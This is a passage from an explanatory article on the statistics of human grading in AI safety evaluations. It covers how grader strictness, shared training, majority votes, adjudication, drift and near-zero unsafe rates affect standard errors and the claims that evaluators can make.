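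Using the same graders for both models also creates a risk that a grader's first judgement will influence the second. Gennaro and colleagues used separate readers for MRI so that no one would remember a patient's earlier images. Other imaging studies keep the same readers but separate the two readings of a case by at least a month, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. They also randomize the order of cases and tests to reduce bias from learning.

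Random order matters because a bias that all graders share doesn't appear as an interaction. Suppose everyone grades model 1 first and then becomes two points stricter through practice. Model 2 will look two points less safe, however many graders there are, and the standard error won't reflect this bias. If the evaluators mix the two models' responses in random order, the change in strictness affects both models about equally. Random mixing also helps when a new panel regrades old responses.

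Evaluators should also hide which model wrote each response, as in the statistical programming study. Otherwise, graders may expect the newer model to be safer and grade it more leniently. Blinding can't remove preferences about style, because graders still see the style, and a distinctive one may reveal which model wrote the response.

Some evaluators show the two responses side by side, so their order on the screen may also introduce bias. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French grammar, randomised the order of the two sentences in each pair to make annotators less likely to keep choosing the same position.

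Side-by-side grading sometimes improves agreement between graders. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared it with grading one translation at a time. For the shortest Chinese–English passages, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.32 side by side and 0.22 separately, but for the longest it was 0.17 and 0.20. Side-by-side grading could also distort the estimate of each model's own unsafe rate, because a mildly harmful answer may look acceptable beside a much worse one.

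### Safety claims about levels and contrasts

Whether a grader's strictness matters depends on the claim that the evaluators want to make.

| Claim | Type | Effect of general strictness |
|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than 5% of responses break the rules" | Level | Remains in full |
| "The new model is safer than the old one", same panel | Contrast | Mostly cancels |
| "The safeguard lowers the unsafe rate", same panel with and without it | Contrast | Mostly cancels |
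| "The rate has fallen since last year", new panel | Difference between two separately graded levels | Enters twice |

The same ratings can show that one model is safer than another without showing that its unsafe rate is below a fixed limit. Suppose the fifteen graders find 25% of the new model's responses unsafe and 30% of the old model's. The difference is five points, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the new model is probably safer. But the margin on the new model's own rate is 5.7 points, so its interval extends to almost 31%, and the ratings don't clearly show that the model meets a release rule requiring an unsafe rate below 30%.

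For some release decisions, a developer only needs to show that a new model is not meaningfully less safe than its predecessor. Hillis and Schartz describe a noninferiority test for this, in which researchers decide in advance how large a loss they would accept. If the two models have the same observed unsafe rate, a comparison using the fifteen shared graders can rule out a four-point increase, but one using two separate panels can't, because its margin of error is 7.8 points.

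Grader strictness can change the percentage reduction even when it doesn't change the difference. Suppose the unsafe rate falls from 20% to 10%. If every grader were five points stricter, the rates would be 25% and 15%. The difference would still be ten points, but the reduction would shrink from 50% to 40%. If stricter graders instead multiplied both rates by 1.5, to 30% and 15%, the reduction would stay at 50% and the difference would grow to 15 points. Evaluators can calculate both figures for each grader and see which varies less across the panel.

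## Where the assumptions behind the corrections fail

The corrected standard errors, for both single rates and comparisons, assume that evaluators assign responses to graders at random, that graders form their standards independently and keep them, and that each score is the plain average of its ratings. Safety evaluations often depart from these assumptions, usually for good practical reasons. Most departures make the corrected interval too narrow, though some make it too wide.

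### Specialists who grade their own subjects

A sensible evaluator sends responses about self-harm to clinicians and responses about malware to security experts. The evaluator then can't tell from the ratings whether a high unsafe rate for malware comes from worse responses or from stricter experts.

Suppose the fifteen graders form three groups of five, and each group grades a third of the 1,000 responses. Each third covers a different subject, and the true unsafe rates for the three subjects are 10%, 25% and 40%. Two-way clustering measures each rating from the overall average, so it treats differences between subjects as differences in grader strictness. The estimated standard error is about 0.042, while the true figure is 0.028. An analyst can remove this excess by measuring each rating from the average for its own subject.

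But that adjustment also removes any strictness that the experts in one field share. If this shared strictness varies across fields with a standard deviation of five points, the true standard error rises to 0.040, but the adjusted calculation still gives 0.028.

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety benchmark for six Asian countries and territories, with three local graders for each response. For South Korea, nine people hired through a vendor graded the responses to English prompts, and nine research partners graded the responses to Korean prompts. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was above 0.9 for the English prompts and about 0.5 for the Korean ones. Because the language and the graders both differed, we can't tell from these data which caused the gap. Parrish and colleagues advise care in comparing locations, partly because the teams also combined their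 ratings in different ways.

Differences in grader harshness can't be confused with differences in quality if every grader judges everything. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative teamwork with AI, the harshest and most lenient of four raters differed by an estimated 2.3 points. All four scored every team, so this difference didn't affect comparisons between teams.

A cheaper option is an anchor set, a small group of responses that everyone grades. For *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset of indirect expressions of self-harm, three clinicians and three peer-support practitioners independently labelled the same 30 cases to calibrate automated graders. Evaluators could use a similar set to compare specialists' strictness. With the noise variance from the main example, each grader's unsafe rate on the anchor set would have a standard error of 5.5 points with 30 responses and 3 points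 with 100. The comparison helps only if graders are about as strict on the anchor responses as they are in their own subjects.

### Graders who learned the same standard

Graders can also share a standard because they had the same training, work for the same vendor or discuss hard cases together. The grader term then has two parts:

variance of the panel's average strictness = shared variance + individual variance/J

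Recruiting more graders from the same source reduces only the error that is individual to each grader. If 0.002 of the grader variance of 0.01 is shared, the shared error has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. This error moves every rating in the same direction, so a correction based on differences between graders leaves it out.

| Graders | Reported standard error | True standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
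|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.6 points | 5.2 points | 67% |
| 150 | 1.3 points | 4.7 points | 42% |

The larger panel is slightly more accurate, but its interval shrinks so much that it misses the true rate more often. (These figures assume that a repeat of the study would use a newly trained panel.)

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to the people whose preferences help train language models. If 1,000 workers in groups of 200 each give one rating, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, together they give about as much precision as 48 independent ratings. Hiring more people into the same five groups could never raise that number above 50, for the same reason that Zhang and Martinez found little benefit in asking one model repeatedly. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that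 nobody has measured the correlation directly for these workers.

Education researchers have tested how multiple membership models perform when the groups are correlated. *The Effect of Correlated Clusters on Parameter Estimates in Multiple Membership Models* (Feng, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) reports correlations of 0.39 to 0.48 between the effects of the successive schools a pupil attended, based on SAT maths data. In the paper's simulations, such correlations made the estimated variance between schools too large and its standard error much too small. They had little effect on the standard error of the intercept, the closest equivalent to an unsafe rate.

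This is only partly reassuring. Feng and colleagues simulated 50 to 200 schools and correlated those that a pupil moved between, so many schools were probably still unrelated to each other. In a safety evaluation, by contrast, a vendor's training can shift every grader's scores at once.

High agreement doesn't rule out a shared error. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), annotators met weekly to discuss examples, and their agreement was on average 0.248 higher than in earlier data from crowd workers who had no such meetings. They may have understood the definitions better or adopted each other's opinions. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and language models, estimates how far agreement reflects correct labels and how far it reflects shared bias.

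Language models are an extreme example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models' verdicts with known labels. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The nine votes provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Human graders may make less similar mistakes, but the number of graders alone doesn't show how much independent evidence they provide.

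Evaluators can record each rating before any discussion. They can also recruit and train several teams separately, have them all grade an anchor set, and cluster the standard errors by team. Two teams are enough to reveal a large difference in standards but too few for a useful confidence interval.

### Majority votes, adjudication and single flags

Many evaluations publish one label per response, often the majority verdict of three graders. The earlier formulas don't apply to such labels, because the effect of one grader's strictness depends on how the others vote.

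Suppose graders B and C each flag a response as unsafe with probability p. Grader A's vote decides the majority only if B and C split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). If A is d points more likely than average to flag the response, the probability of an "unsafe" label rises by 2p(1 − p)d points. The average of the three ratings would rise by d/3 points. If a single flag is enough to label a response unsafe, A's vote decides the label whenever B and C both pass the response, which has probability (1 − p)².

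The table shows how many points one grader's extra point of strictness adds to the expected score.

| Chance that each other grader flags the response | Average | Majority of three | Any flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A majority vote therefore reduces the effect of strictness on clear-cut responses and increases it when p is between about 21% and 79%. In the main example, two graders disagree on 20% of responses. If a strict grader is equally strict on every response, a majority vote reduces the grader part of the standard error from 2.6 to 1.5 points.

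Graders probably differ most on borderline responses. If all the disagreement came from 40% of the responses, and graders were evenly divided on each of those, taking a majority vote would raise the grader part of the standard error to 3.9 points. An analyst who applies the formula for averages to majority labels could get a standard error that is too large or too small.

The danger is small when graders are very consistent. The three experts in the study by Li and colleagues disagreed on about 2% of cases, so replacing any one of them could have changed at most that share of the majority labels.

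Adjudication can give one person much more influence than an ordinary grader has. In *IndicSafe*, a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Suppose two people grade each response, and one adjudicator settles the 20% on which they disagree. The adjudicator's strictness on disputed responses then has a weight of 0.2 in the headline rate, three times the weight of someone who does a fifteenth of the grading. If adjudicators typically differ by 25 percentage points on such responses, the choice of adjudicator adds a standard error of five points. This error can't be estimated from the ratings if the same person settles every dispute. To estimate it, a second adjudicator could independently settle a sample of the disputes.

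The any-flag rule is the most sensitive to strict graders when violations are rare. It also changes what the evaluation measures. If three graders each have an independent 5% chance of flagging any given response, the average score is 5%, the majority rule gives 0.7%, and the any-flag rule gives 14%.

Evaluators who use any of these rules should keep the individual ratings. They can then fit a model to those ratings, simulate the votes of new panels and apply the same rule to each simulated vote. If they also publish the plain average, readers can use the simpler corrections.

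### Standards that change during the work

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. They also gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches, which may indicate inattention, though the trend was weak for one student.

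Agreement among the three students was 0.98 on tweets they all labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues treat closeness in time as a predictor of quality. The labelling tool hid the students' answers from each other, but students working at the same moment might have talked, so near-perfect agreement could be a sign that their labels were not independent.

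Fatigue that makes ratings more random has a limited effect, because the extra noise averages out over many responses. Separate drift by each grader is also a fairly small problem. If the work comes in five batches and each grader's strictness also varies by ten points from batch to batch, independently of the other graders, a model with one constant effect per grader would understate the standard error by about 7%. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that statistical models of raters typically assume each rater is equally severe with every subject, which may be unrealistic. Two-way clustering doesn't need this assumption, because it allows any pattern of correlation among one grader's ratings.

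A change that all graders share is more serious. If a recalibration meeting halfway through makes everyone four points stricter, the headline rate rises by two points. The differences between graders stay the same, so the standard error doesn't reflect the change.

Evaluators can detect drift in a grader's standard by having the grader unknowingly judge some responses twice, but they need many of these hidden repeats. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which examples of a rhetorical habit in research papers they found annoying. One annotator's rate on recent papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. Among this annotator's 80 hidden repeats, two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed back. Two changes are too few to show whether the standard had shifted, and a rise of 4.4 points would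 be expected to produce only three or four.

Because the study presented items in random order, its comparisons between groups of papers are safer than its absolute rates.

Graders can also drift within one sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined crowd workers who each labelled 200 images. One improved over the first few images, was almost perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half and partly recovered. Shorter sessions and random order help keep any one model or subject from being graded mostly by tired graders.

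If a dataset records who graded what and when, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for drift within sessions and for simultaneous shifts across graders when the rules change. If it has timestamps but doesn't identify the graders, an analyst can still look for sudden changes in the overall rate. Either check is more convincing if evaluators regularly mix old anchor responses into the new work.

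### Unsafe rates near zero

A developer hopes to report an unsafe rate of 1% or less, but an interval of 1.96 standard errors either way works badly near zero. Bowyer and colleagues show that, for independent scores of 0 or 1, the lower limit is negative whenever the observed rate is below

1/(1 + N/1.96²)

With 1,000 responses, the usual 95% confidence interval extends below zero when graders find one to three unsafe responses. If they find none, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions. With no unsafe responses out of 1,000, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.38%.

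The Wilson formula assumes independent scores, so it doesn't correct for shared graders. If the main example had an unsafe rate of 1%, with its variances in the same proportions as before, the true standard error would be about 0.64 points and the ordinary interval would run from −0.3% to 2.3%. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting its ends back to percentages avoids impossible values. This gives 0.3% to 3.5%, which allows more room for the true rate to be higher than the estimate.

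The assumption that grader effects are normally distributed also fails. In this example, graders' unsafe rates would average 1% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so a normal distribution would give a third of the graders negative rates. Most graders might instead flag almost nothing while a few flag several per cent. A small panel could easily include none of the strict graders. Its unsafe rate and estimated grader variance would then both be too low, so the most favourable results would tend to have the shortest intervals.

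The logit model describes such differences better because it adds each grader's strictness on the log-odds scale, so it never implies a negative rate. A grader with a strictness of 0.7 on that scale would flag a response about 2% of the time if an average grader flags it 1% of the time, and 67% of the time if an average grader flags it half the time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a fuller version for scored tests, the many-facet Rasch model, which also has terms for the difficulty of each item and the thresholds between score categories.

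But even this model can't estimate differences between graders who never flag anything. Evaluators can check such a panel by mixing in responses they already know are unsafe. Müller and colleagues similarly gave each crowd worker one conversation known to be low quality and nine chosen at random. If graders miss many of the planted responses, a flag rate of zero is weak evidence that the evaluated model is safe.

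### Datasets without grader identities

Two-way clustering and random-effects models need a record of who graded what, which isn't always available. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the preference datasets used to train language models don't reliably include rater identities.

Papers on language technology also often don't report graders' training, adjudication or agreement, especially when the task is to evaluate a model. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, using a language model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. An earlier review, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), found that 55.4% of machine-learning papers with original human labels specified the number of annotators in some way.

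Privacy is rarely a strong reason to withhold graders' identities, since random codes are enough for all the corrections. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual ratings with anonymised identifiers usually carries little risk, because annotators are mostly professionals who have agreed to take part.

Individual ratings can also show which annotators' judgments a combined label fails to reflect. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators with the majority label in several datasets. In one task, judging whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority (a kappa below 0.3).

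If the identities are missing but the number of graders is known, a reader can still do a sensitivity calculation:

corrected standard error = √(published standard error² + assumed grader variance/effective number of graders)

The next table applies this to a published standard error of 1.1 points, which gives a margin of 2.2 points. The three assumed standard deviations are roughly those for the three researchers who checked GPT-4o's labels, for the main example and for DICES.

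| Assumed standard deviation of graders' unsafe rates | 5 graders | 15 graders | 50 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 3.1 points | 2.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 points | 9.0 points | 5.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 18 points | 15.9 points | 9.4 points | 5.4 points |

The entries are 95% margins of error and assume equal workloads. If a few people did most of the grading, the entry for a smaller number of graders is more appropriate.

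A reader can also work backwards from a conclusion. Suppose fifteen graders find an unsafe rate of 25%, and the developer's limit is 30%. The 95% interval stays below the limit as long as the graders' standard deviation is less than about 8.9 points. The reader can then judge whether the graders are plausibly that consistent, without choosing a single value for the standard deviation.

The worst case can be calculated even without knowing the number of graders. If each response has three different graders with equal weights, no grader can have more than a third of the total weight, so the effective number of graders is at least three. If the standard deviation between graders is ten points, the grader part of the standard error is at most 5.8 points.

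### A pool that is wrong together

All these calculations estimate how far a panel's result might be from the average judgement of its grader pool, but they can't be used to check whether that average is right.

In the smaller of the two DICES datasets, Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict with a label that one trust and safety expert assigned and five others verified. Of all 350 conversations, 30% (about 105) were labeled "unsafe" by the expert and "safe" by the crowd. The reverse was true for 4%.

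That second share was probably much higher. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for a sample with "unsafe" labels on about half of the conversations. If the experts labelled half of the 350 as unsafe, the crowd's majority missed about 60% of those. Neither figure applies to ordinary chatbot use, because the conversations came from people trying to provoke unsafe replies.

The two sets of labels give unsafe rates of 30% and 4%, a gap of 26 points. The standard error for the 104 crowd graders, allowing for their differences in strictness, was only about two points. Hiring thousands more people from the same crowd would have made the estimate of the crowd's opinion more precise but barely changed the gap.

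The experts may be wrong in some disputed cases. They write the guidelines for graders, so their labels may partly reflect company policy. The majority rule may also explain some of the gap, because a conversation that 45% of the crowd considered unsafe could still count as safe. A third of the individual ratings were "unsafe", which suggests that many crowd graders shared the experts' concerns about at least some of these conversations.

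Evaluators can estimate how expert grades would differ from the crowd's by having experts regrade a random sample of the responses the crowd graded. If disagreements are as common as in DICES, regrading 200 responses would estimate the gap between crowd and expert grades to within about seven percentage points. That margin leaves out variation among experts. Having several experts grade the sample independently would show how much the gap depends on which expert grades it.
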